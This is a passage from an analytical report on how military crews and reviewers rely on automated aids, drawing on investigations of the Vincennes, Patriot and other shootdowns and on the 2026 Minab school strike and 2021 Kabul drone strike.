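A more recent study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, asked 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel to make a decision closer to a real engagement. The experiments used a detailed replica of an AI system that supports military targeting, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

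*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants in one study approved strikes more readily when human intelligence officers supplied the information than when an AI system did. The gap was widest when the expected harm to civilians was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

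The sample is much larger and more relevant than a class of cadets, and the result challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. It also differs from the aircraft surveys, where it hardly mattered to the cadets whether advice came from a human or an AI. The stakes may explain the difference, since people have a stronger reason to want intelligence from a person when approving a strike that will kill civilians than when naming an aircraft.

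Calling the gap "algorithm aversion" assumes that the AI's information deserved as much weight as the officers'. If participants knew nothing about either source's record, they may have had good reason to prefer the officers'. More detail may have helped them judge the intelligence, or only made them more comfortable with the machine. Closing the gap is an improvement only if a larger share of the strikes they then approve are the right ones.

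Comparing two sources also can't rule out rubber-stamping. A reviewer who approves nine out of ten wrong targets, whether they come from a machine or from human analysts, would show no bias towards the machine.

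## What investigations of air-defence shootdowns found

In the cases below, trained crews fired missiles at aircraft they would have left alone if they had known who was on board. Official investigators then worked out what had gone wrong, and could often check the crews' memories against recordings of the equipment's measurements.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The main source, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's findings and comments on them by two officers senior to him, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe. Fogarty had magnetic tapes on which Aegis, the ship's combat system, had recorded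 its radar measurements and most operators' button presses.

The ship had been fighting Iranian gunboats for four minutes when the airliner took off. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners and military aircraft shared. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and new rules afterwards clarified that captains could fire without waiting to be shot at.

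| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New contact at 47 nautical miles and 900 feet | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian transponder code | Reported a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told the regional commander they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain held fire |
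| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reported, late in this minute, that it was descending |
| 06:54:05 | 12 miles, about 12,400 feet, still climbing | Captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | First missile hit |

### How the airliner became an F-14

The flight was first labelled an assumed enemy because the task force had a standing order for its ships to treat every aircraft that took off from Iran as one. Crist later said he would correct that order. The identification supervisor looked for the flight in the airline timetable, but it had left 27 minutes late.

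The airliner's transponder sent code 6760 throughout the flight in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. At about 06:50 the supervisor saw a different reply, code 1100 in Mode II, on a separate IFF display. Mode II is a military mode, and intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice network.

The reply almost certainly came from another aircraft. The display showed replies from an area that the operator had to set by hand. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the airliner, but the area stayed over the airfield, which was by then roughly seven miles behind. Atmospheric conditions that morning could carry radio signals unusually far, so the ship may have picked up a reply from a military aircraft parked on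 the ground. Fogarty could not establish which aircraft had sent it.

Another sailor, the tactical information coordinator, queried the airliner again and got only the civilian code. This should have weakened the case for an F-14, though a fighter could also have switched off its military mode. According to Crist, the air-defence team had been convinced it was an F-14 since the supervisor's report. A console operator typed "F-14" beside the contact on the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers. One officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.

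### The climbing aircraft reported as descending

The airliner never descended before the missiles hit. Yet in the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, the coordinator reported that it was losing height, and he repeated this whenever the voice network was free. Three other sailors supported him, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently or had only heard him say it, in which case their agreement added no evidence.

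Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is already sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have confused altitude with range, which really was falling, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. A 1992 thesis listed in The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655* looked at organisational causes instead of stress, the main focus of earlier studies.

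The design of the displays made the mistake easier to miss. The large screen showed a contact's position, course and speed but could not show altitude in real time. Officers had to read it from a small block of text on a console. Rogers didn't normally use his own console, because he thought his operators were better trained to read them. The officer beside him, who advised him on air threats, didn't check either. Crist wrote that a glance at the console in front of that officer would have shown the altitude increasing.

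Memories are unreliable evidence of what the displays showed. Several sailors recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet around the time of firing, when the airliner was above 12,000 feet. One of them had apparently remembered the altitude from 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreckage was falling.

### The changed track number

Rogers later favoured another explanation. When the airliner took off, Vincennes gave it track number 4474, but the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, had numbered it 4131. Within about a minute the linked computers recognised the duplicate and kept 4131. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that Rogers asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the aircraft that now had that number, an American jet far away.

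Fogarty's data give this account some support. At 06:51 a British warship reported a friendly aircraft, more than 100 miles to the south-east, over the data link as track 4474. A minute later an operator on Vincennes called up that track for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots. The airliner never flew much faster than 385 knots, yet the Vincennes crew afterwards reported its speed as 445. Confusing altitude with range would not explain that figure.

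Fogarty found that no track crossover had occurred, but he had checked only whether two aircraft ever shared the number 4131. His finding doesn't rule out that somebody asked about the old number.

The timing is a bigger problem for Rogers's explanation. The airliner lost the number 4474 at about 06:48, but Rogers first heard of a threat at about 06:50, so his explanation works only if somebody was still using the old number. The system also dropped the distant jet's track by about 06:53:45, roughly when Fogarty thought the false reports of descent began. Some sailors remembered hearing of a descent earlier, when the airliner was still 20 miles away, which would fit Rogers's explanation. The tapes can't settle the matter because they did not record what Rogers called up on his console.

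### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

The U.S. Department of Defense investigation doesn't support the common claim that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew ignored that identification. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, a judgement left to people. People had entered both labels shown on the screen, first "unknown, assumed enemy" and later "F-14". The only automatic identification rule the report describes covered contacts flying above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots, which would never have included an airliner.

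Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's steady climb and Mode III code, and plotted its position inside a commercial airway. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. The crew trusted a misleading reply on one display and what a colleague said, and failed to use accurate data from another display, so this was not a simple case of automation bias.

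Confidence in Aegis may still have done some harm aboard Sides. Its captain, David Carlson, judged the contact harmless. He had seen no radar emissions from it, he doubted that an F-14 could do much to a ship, and its course would not take it close to his own. According to a U.S. Naval Institute account, he also thought the contact had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command reports that he kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture. Carlson could more easily stay calm because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

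### What Rogers had to go on

Many of the reasons Rogers gave for firing would have applied equally to an airliner. The contact had left a shared airfield and was flying straight at the ship. But by 06:54 Vincennes was one mile from the centreline of the airway, so any aircraft using that route would have come almost directly towards it. Rogers also thought it suspicious that the aircraft was off the centreline, but it was 3.4 miles off in a corridor 20 miles wide.

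The aircraft's silence was also weak evidence. Vincennes had broadcast warnings on a military and a civilian distress frequency. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian one, because he was busy with the climb and air traffic control. It was also unclear which aircraft the warnings were meant for. Under the theory of ideal use, a friendly or neutral pilot was about as likely to stay silent as an attacker, so silence should hardly have changed the odds that the aircraft was hostile. The reported military code and descent would have pointed much more clearly to a fighter, but both reports were wrong.

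The odds beforehand that an unknown aircraft was attacking are harder to judge. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had come five months earlier. On an ordinary morning, an attack was very unlikely. But Iranian fighters had taken off during a clash with the US Navy in April, so an aircraft that appeared during a gun battle deserved more suspicion than usual.

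Rogers also had only about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and firing, and for much of that time he was watching the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and equipment to the floor.

Rogers had earlier moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him. That officer also had to report to headquarters by radio, which left him less able to assess the contact himself. His less experienced replacement repeatedly pressed the wrong button and took more than a minute to complete the firing sequence. Fogarty thought the coordinator had taken the lead partly because he saw the replacement as weak. The change left Rogers without a second check on what he was hearing.

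### Who the inquiry blamed

Fogarty found no negligence and judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Crowe went further and held Iran mainly responsible, because its boats had started the fight and its controllers had let an airliner fly into it. His argument omits Fogarty's finding that Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the engagement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, the investigation did fault the officer who advised Rogers for not adequately verifying the information he passed on.

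The senior officers disagreed about whether the errors had mattered. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 report, the contact would have remained an assumed enemy and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also doubted that a correct altitude would have settled the issue. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal.

Rogers's conduct supports Crist's view. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, he had permission to fire and had been told it was an F-14, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. He was evidently still weighing the evidence, so an accurate report that the aircraft was climbing might have changed his mind.

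Crowe nevertheless made a valid point about the starting assumption when he told reporters that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to establish that the aircraft was not joining the fight. Once a crew has labelled a contact an assumed enemy, it wants proof that the contact is harmless, but an airliner pilot who doesn't know the crew is asking can't provide it.

The recommendations dealt mostly with equipment and training. Fogarty wanted the large screen to be able to show altitude, and the IFF display to follow a selected contact automatically. Crowe suggested displaying whether a contact was ascending or descending. He also wanted the ship's air-defence officers to confirm or reject important reports as the captain came close to firing.

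### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003 a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing its two crew. This time the system itself misidentified the aircraft. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming directly at the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the contact by IFF, received no reply, and fired in self-defence.

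The Patriot computer classified missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent to land. The RAF board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change.

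The missing IFF reply must have looked like separate confirmation, but the system had already counted it among the signs of a hostile missile.

The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had tested the encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. Crews had a procedure for returning without a working transponder, but they could use it only if they knew theirs had failed.

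The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, but the codes would have made no difference if the Tornado's whole transponder had lost power.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they couldn't see the wider air picture. The board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

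Army training had taught Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". It concentrated on generic threats and paid little attention to spotting false alarms. The Ministry of Defence summary lists training as one of eight contributory factors. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft while following its rules for self-defence. Scott McCarthy later analysed the case in an MIT thesis, using an accident model designed to find failures of control across the whole system instead of a single broken part. The model suits this accident because the crew did roughly what the Army had trained them to do.

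Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The system had again classified a friendly jet as a missile, this time a ballistic one. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot operated largely automatically, that its crews had learned to trust it, and that IFF had performed poorly. It recommended giving operators more control.

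The board also noted that real targets had been rare. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken an aircraft for a missile only once in 10,000 sorties, it would still have produced about four false missile labels, nearly a third of the total. A crew could therefore have seen the system make no errors for weeks and still have had good reason to question the next alarm.

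John Hawley, a psychologist who studied these shootdowns for the US Army, doubted that telling operators to pay more attention would be enough. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely needs intervention, and that Army training had drilled crews in routines without teaching them to judge when to overrule the machine. Designers had in effect made operators responsible for catching rare errors without giving them the skill or information to do it.

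### Three other shootdowns

In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The helicopters were using the wrong code for that area in one IFF mode, and investigators never fully established why the encrypted mode gave no lasting friendly reply. Before firing, the fighter pilots also flew past the helicopters to identify them by sight.

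The lead pilot took the helicopters for Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks, which changed their outline. His wingman then radioed that he could see two helicopters, and the leader took this as agreement that they were Hinds. The crew of a radar aircraft overseeing the area had earlier tracked the helicopters as friendly but did not intervene. About eight minutes passed between the first radar contact and the attack, much longer than the Patriot crew had. The extra time helped little, because the pilots made only a brief pass and nobody asked the wingman what he had recognised.

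In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. Iran had just fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and expected retaliation. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that soldiers had moved the launcher and failed to realign it with north. The airliner's direction on the display was therefore off by more than 100 degrees, so an aircraft climbing away from the city's airport looked like one approaching it. As with the IFF display on Vincennes, the operator saw misleading information because of how someone had set up the equipment.

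The operator could not get a message through to his command centre and fired without permission, about 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft. Canadian investigators objected that Iran had not explained why the launcher was misaligned or why the airspace was still open to airliners.

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship had been defending the carrier group against missiles and drones from Yemen, and its crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile. The Navy's investigation, published a year later, concluded that the captain was wrong to fire given all the information available. It also described faults in the ship's identification equipment and poor coordination within the carrier group.

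### What accident reports can show

| Case | What the aid showed | Was it right? | Did the crew follow it? | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, Aegis radar | Aircraft climbing | Yes | No | Under 4 minutes |
| Vincennes, IFF display | Military code | No, probably from another aircraft | Yes | Under 4 minutes |
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | No | Yes | About 1 minute |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | No | Yes | Short |
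| Black Hawks, 1994 | No lasting friendly reply | Inconclusive | Pilots looked for themselves and were wrong | About 8 minutes |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Aircraft in the wrong direction | No | Yes | About 45 seconds |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unreliable identification data | No | Crew took the jet for a missile | Short |

Most rows show a crew acting on a misleading aid, but this doesn't show that crews usually trust aids too much, because nobody investigates when a crew believes a correct label and lets an airliner pass. Suppose an aid assesses 100,000 friendly aircraft and wrongly labels 10 of them hostile, and crews always follow it. They would shoot down ten aircraft, and all ten reports would describe crews who trusted a faulty aid. The reports would leave out the 99,990 aircraft that crews correctly let pass by following the same aid. Laboratory studies of misuse can calculate a rate because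 researchers record every trial, including those that end well.

Inquiries into failures to fire at a real threat can also push practice toward firing sooner. After the attack on the Stark, the Navy clarified its captains' authority to fire first, and less than 14 months later a captain who fired first shot down an airliner, killing 290 civilians. The Navy could not learn from either incident how many airliners a given rule would endanger for each ship it protected.

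Hindsight affects how people read the evidence. Anyone who knows that the contact was an airliner notices the civilian code, the climb and the officer who said it might be commercial. If the contact had been an F-14, that officer's remark would look like a distraction, and Rogers's decision to wait at 20 miles might look reckless. Readers of a timeline also see each fact once, in order, while the crew heard them over a crowded voice network, mixed with reports about gunboats.

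Investigators may have reasons to be lenient. Fogarty worked for the regional command that oversaw the operation, and Iran investigated its own military's mistake. The most reliable findings are those based on recordings. The tapes show that the airliner was climbing. Whether Rogers would have held fire if he had known this is a matter of judgement, and two senior officers disagreed about it after reading the same report.

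To find out how often crews get these decisions right, researchers would need records of encounters in which nobody fired. Such records can exist, since Fogarty's exhibits include an analysis of the challenges and warnings issued to aircraft during the month before the shootdown.

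## Strikes in which an early misclassification was never corrected

Most of the air-defence crews had only minutes to notice a mistake. The Americans who struck a school in Iran in 2026 had years, and those who struck a family's car in Kabul in 2021 had about eight hours. In both cases somebody misclassified the target early on, and nobody corrected the error before the missile hit.

### A school that used to be part of a base

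Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School was in Minab, a city of about 80,000 people in southern Iran. It stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, and its building had once been inside the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images in which a wall separating the school from the base appears between 2013 and 2016. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the most detailed account of what went wrong. It reports that the walls and separate entrances were apparently finished by 2017, and that a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

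American records still listed the site as a Guard facility. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a June Bloomberg article carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site while studying possible targets in Iran. In 2019 the analyst recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst noticed the building looked like a school and told one other person.

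The Times also reported that targeting staff were using seven-year-old imagery. If so, the pictures dated from about 2019, when the pitch and the walls were already there, so old imagery can't fully explain the mistake. Either nobody looked closely at the pictures, or people who already believed the building was a naval facility saw nothing in them to change their minds.

The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff often update it by hand. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies". According to the June article, MIDB is still the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists under American targeting doctrine, as revised in April 2026. A building wrongly recorded as a naval facility is therefore likely to be missing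 from the no-strike list too.

Keeping such records current takes a lot of work. In the mid-2010s, some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff set out to update several thousand targets there, and updating the most important ones took more than a year.

### From the record to the missile

In late February 2026 the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming opening attack on Iran, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Guard's navy was a high-priority target for US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign. Staff loaded the Minab site, with its old label, into the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets, and the site came out among those recommended for the first day. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said that staff had spent hours preparing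 such lists in past wars, and that Maven cut much of the work to minutes.

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders traditionally all help review a target. Confidence in the site's military label stayed high throughout these reviews, according to The New Indian Express, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Extra reviewers add little protection when they all rely on the same database entry, and each approval may only have made the next reviewer more confident.

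Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that Centcom officers then worked out the strike's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database.

Vetting, the optional review of the intelligence behind a target, was one of two further checks that might have caught the error. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom did review targets beforehand, but according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it remains unclear whether it formally vetted them.

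The other was a review by the Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists. According to Michigan Public (2026), these teams help check that targets are military and draw up no-strike lists. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their numbers by about 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that none of these specialists reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have exposed the mistake.

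The missiles hit during lessons on the morning of Saturday 28 February. According to the September article, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds. A New York Times analysis carried by TribLive found precise hits on at least six Guard buildings as well as the school, which suggests somebody had aimed at each building.

Accounts differ on the time between the strikes. A teacher quoted in Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* remembered two sounds almost at once, while a photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* refers to two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. If the longer interval is right, someone might have had time to see what the first missile hit.

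### How many people died

There is no agreed death toll. ProPublica and Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* report early figures from Iranian officials and state media. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives later counts by Minab's prosecutor and by a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. The Spanish news agency EFE visited the ruins in November for ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026).

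| Who gave the figure | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian health officials | More than 165 | Most of them under 12 |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Most of them |
| Iranian authorities, to the New York Times | At least 175 | Not given |
| Bloomberg, June | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| UN mission | 157 | 123 |
| EFE, November | 156 | 120 pupils |

The later, more detailed death counts nearly agree. EFE lists 47 girls, 73 boys, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. The prosecutor's categories, as Shalev gives them, add up to 155, one fewer than his total. In March an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that nobody outside the regime had confirmed the deaths, and asked why boys would be in a girls' school. The UN mission has since made its own count, and EFE's breakdown includes more boys than girls.

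### What Washington has admitted

President Donald Trump first claimed that Iran was responsible, then said he didn't know enough about it. In June he said that he didn't think the United States was to blame and that it might never be possible to determine fault. He told Fox News on 14 July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, has gone further than the president. Shalev reports that he told Congress in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. He also testified that the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. The UN mission found no evidence of military use of the school. Both accounts could be true if missiles were on the base and the school was on the other side of the wall. In that case the base was a lawful target and the school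 wasn't, which is Just Security's position.

Hegseth announced the formal inquiry in March, led by a general from outside Centcom. Bloomberg reported in June that the general had submitted it in April, and officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. As of 27 November 2026, when ABC Color carried EFE's report, the Pentagon had still not published the inquiry's conclusions. Nearly everything known about the inquiry therefore comes from people who spoke anonymously.

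| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Walls separated the school from the base years earlier | Satellite images that anyone can buy |
| An American Tomahawk hit the school | Missile fragments and Cooper's testimony |
| The school was the point of aim | The UN mission and images of precise hits nearby |
| The target database still called it a Guard facility | Unnamed officials, in several news reports |
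| An analyst commented on the changes in 2019 | Unnamed people, in Bloomberg and, less exactly, the New York Times |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Unnamed officials, in Bloomberg |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials, in Bloomberg |

The claim that the label was outdated is the best supported of those that rest on unnamed sources. Different newspapers reported it from their own sources, and it fits the satellite images. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike* also reports that a source close to the White House blamed "bad intel; old maps". The claim about Maven has weaker support. Many outlets have repeated it, but mostly by summarising one Bloomberg article.

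The UN mission reported that the United States relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and failed to verify it properly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If that is correct, planners had a new reason to strike in addition to the old label, and the label may have made the intelligence easier to believe. Bloomberg's two articles don't mention a commander.

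The mission concluded that the strike was a war crime because the United States had acted recklessly, knowing of a substantial risk that it would hit a civilian building. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Some lawyers have also criticised its reasoning. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026), for example, argues that the report could have said more to make its case convincing.

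Bloomberg reported that everyone was confident in the label. That is hard to reconcile with recklessness, because people who are sure a building is military don't think they are taking a risk. But the Pentagon had known for years that its target records were often out of date. Even if nobody doubts any particular target, a command can know that some of its 1,000 targets are probably wrong, which is a reason to check them all.

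### Whether AI was to blame

People suspected AI almost immediately. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American forces were using Maven, partly powered by Anthropic's Claude, and Cooper confirmed that they were using "a variety of advanced AI tools".

On 18 March, Albergotti (2026) gave a different explanation in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said that the site had probably been on a list people had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had not entered this information in the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, and that even an internet search might have prevented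 it. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings.

Bloomberg's September article is consistent with this account of where the error began and adds a reason why nobody caught it. Officials involved in the inquiry said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but that users' understanding of a tool often comes to differ from the contract's terms.

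If the officials are right, this was an unusual error of omission. The staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, but the software may never have been checking for that problem, and the screen could look the same either way. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 target records are out of date. If the software catches 16 of them and raises no false alarms, only 4 of the remaining 984 are outdated, so the absence of a warning lowers the chance that a record is outdated from 2% to about 0.4%. If the software doesn't check for outdated records, the chance stays at 2%.

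Nobody has shown that an AI system chose the school. Bloomberg reports that the site went into Maven and came out among the recommended targets, but does not say whether software ranked it or whether a person would have picked it anyway. There is also no public estimate of how much time the faster process left for checking each target. Reviewers with more time might still have approved the school as a target if they had relied on the same database.

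### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. American forces had intelligence that the Islamic State's Afghan branch planned another attack using a white Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. That morning they saw a white Corolla at a building they associated with the group and followed it for about eight hours.

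Ahmadi spent the day driving colleagues around, running errands and loading containers into his car. The observers thought the containers might hold explosives. Security-camera footage that the New York Times later obtained from his office showed him filling containers with water to take home.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, presented his review in November 2021. He attributed the strike to "execution errors", confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. He found no violation of law, and thought the crew's conclusion was wrong but not unreasonable given the information they had. The drone's video showed a child at the house about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought the child was easy to miss for anyone not looking for one.

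Said's diagnosis is similar but not identical to the selective weighting that psychologists have measured. In the number experiments, people underweighted evidence that plainly contradicted their choice, whereas most of what the observers saw in Kabul fitted either explanation. An aid worker and a bomber might both make several stops and load heavy containers, so these acts should hardly have changed the observers' estimate of which one they were watching.

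Small misjudgements of each act can add up. Suppose the odds that the driver is a bomber are 1 to 20, and he then does five ordinary things that a bomber and an innocent driver are equally likely to do. The chance that he is a bomber stays at about 5%. But if observers treat each act as twice as likely from a bomber, their odds rise to 32 to 20, or about 62%. Watching for longer makes this worse, because it gives them more ordinary acts to misread.

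The misclassification persisted after the strike. Officials cited a second explosion as evidence of a bomb in the car, and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the strike "righteous". Investigators later decided that a propane tank had probably caused the explosion. The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, 19 days after the strike and a week after the New York Times published evidence that Ahmadi was an aid worker.

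Said's published findings, like the shootdown inquiries, cover only a case that ended badly, and leave out any cars that the same observers followed and then ruled out. But the misreading of the containers is well documented and is the sort of error the term describes.

### Why the same remedy would not fix both

At Minab, someone who examined the site without knowing its label would probably have caught the error, because the playground was visible from space and the school was in public listings. The label was correct until the building changed use, so its age alone was a reason to check it. A rule that target records expire after a year or two unless someone confirms them would have forced that check, provided that the person had to consult a source other than the existing record.

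The Kabul observers watched the car all day. Their classification of it was only hours old, so setting an expiry date wouldn't have helped. They needed somebody to ask what an innocent driver would have done differently. Said recommended placing a person with the strike team to challenge its conclusions. This could work, but a challenger who has watched the same video and read the same warnings may share the team's suspicion. Somebody who starts with the aid organisation's records or a list of local offices would bring separate evidence.

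### Whether better automation would have helped

The case for automation is stronger at Minab, because software can compare old and new satellite images and check a target's coordinates against public maps. Bloomberg reports that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many they caught or missed, or how many false alarms they raised.

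False alarms matter because bases often change without becoming schools. Suppose a database has 10,000 entries, of which 100 have changed from military to civilian use. A tool that flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest would produce 585 warnings, of which only 90 would be real. Analysts could work through 585 files over several months of peace, but probably not in the last few days before a war. The tool would therefore be most useful if it ran continuously, not only when planners drew up a strike list. But in normal practice, as Albergotti describes it, reviewers look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours and send any that seem odd for computer analysis, so a target that nobody doubts never reaches the software.

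A much simpler tool might have been enough. An analyst had already spotted the change in 2019, but the remark didn't lead to a correction in the target database. A program could copy such remarks into the target folder and block approval until somebody answered them, without needing to recognise a school. It would still depend on people considering each remark rather than just clicking to dismiss it.

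Automation would probably have helped less in Kabul. A detector trained to find people might have spotted the child, and its warning could have stopped the launch, but two minutes is a short time to confirm a warning and reach the person about to fire. Software couldn't have told water from explosives inside a closed container seen from the air. A program that scored how suspicious the car's behaviour was might have repeated the observers' mistake if it had started from the same intelligence about a white Corolla.

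An overconfident automated aid could also have made matters worse. Air Force Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting system that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021 but reported 90% confidence. A more useful aid for the Kabul team might have left the driver unlabelled and shown how many other white Corollas had made similar trips that day, which would have given the observers some idea of how ordinary his behaviour was.

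## AI-generated target lists and the people who review them

Officials in the Minab inquiry said that some staff had expected Maven to warn them about outdated intelligence. It is harder to establish how much reviewers rely on such software in general. Accident investigators can reconstruct a single decision from recordings, but most of the evidence about deployed targeting systems comes from interviews, leaks, company demonstrations and casualty counts. Far more of that evidence is about speed than about how well people check the results.

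### What Maven produces

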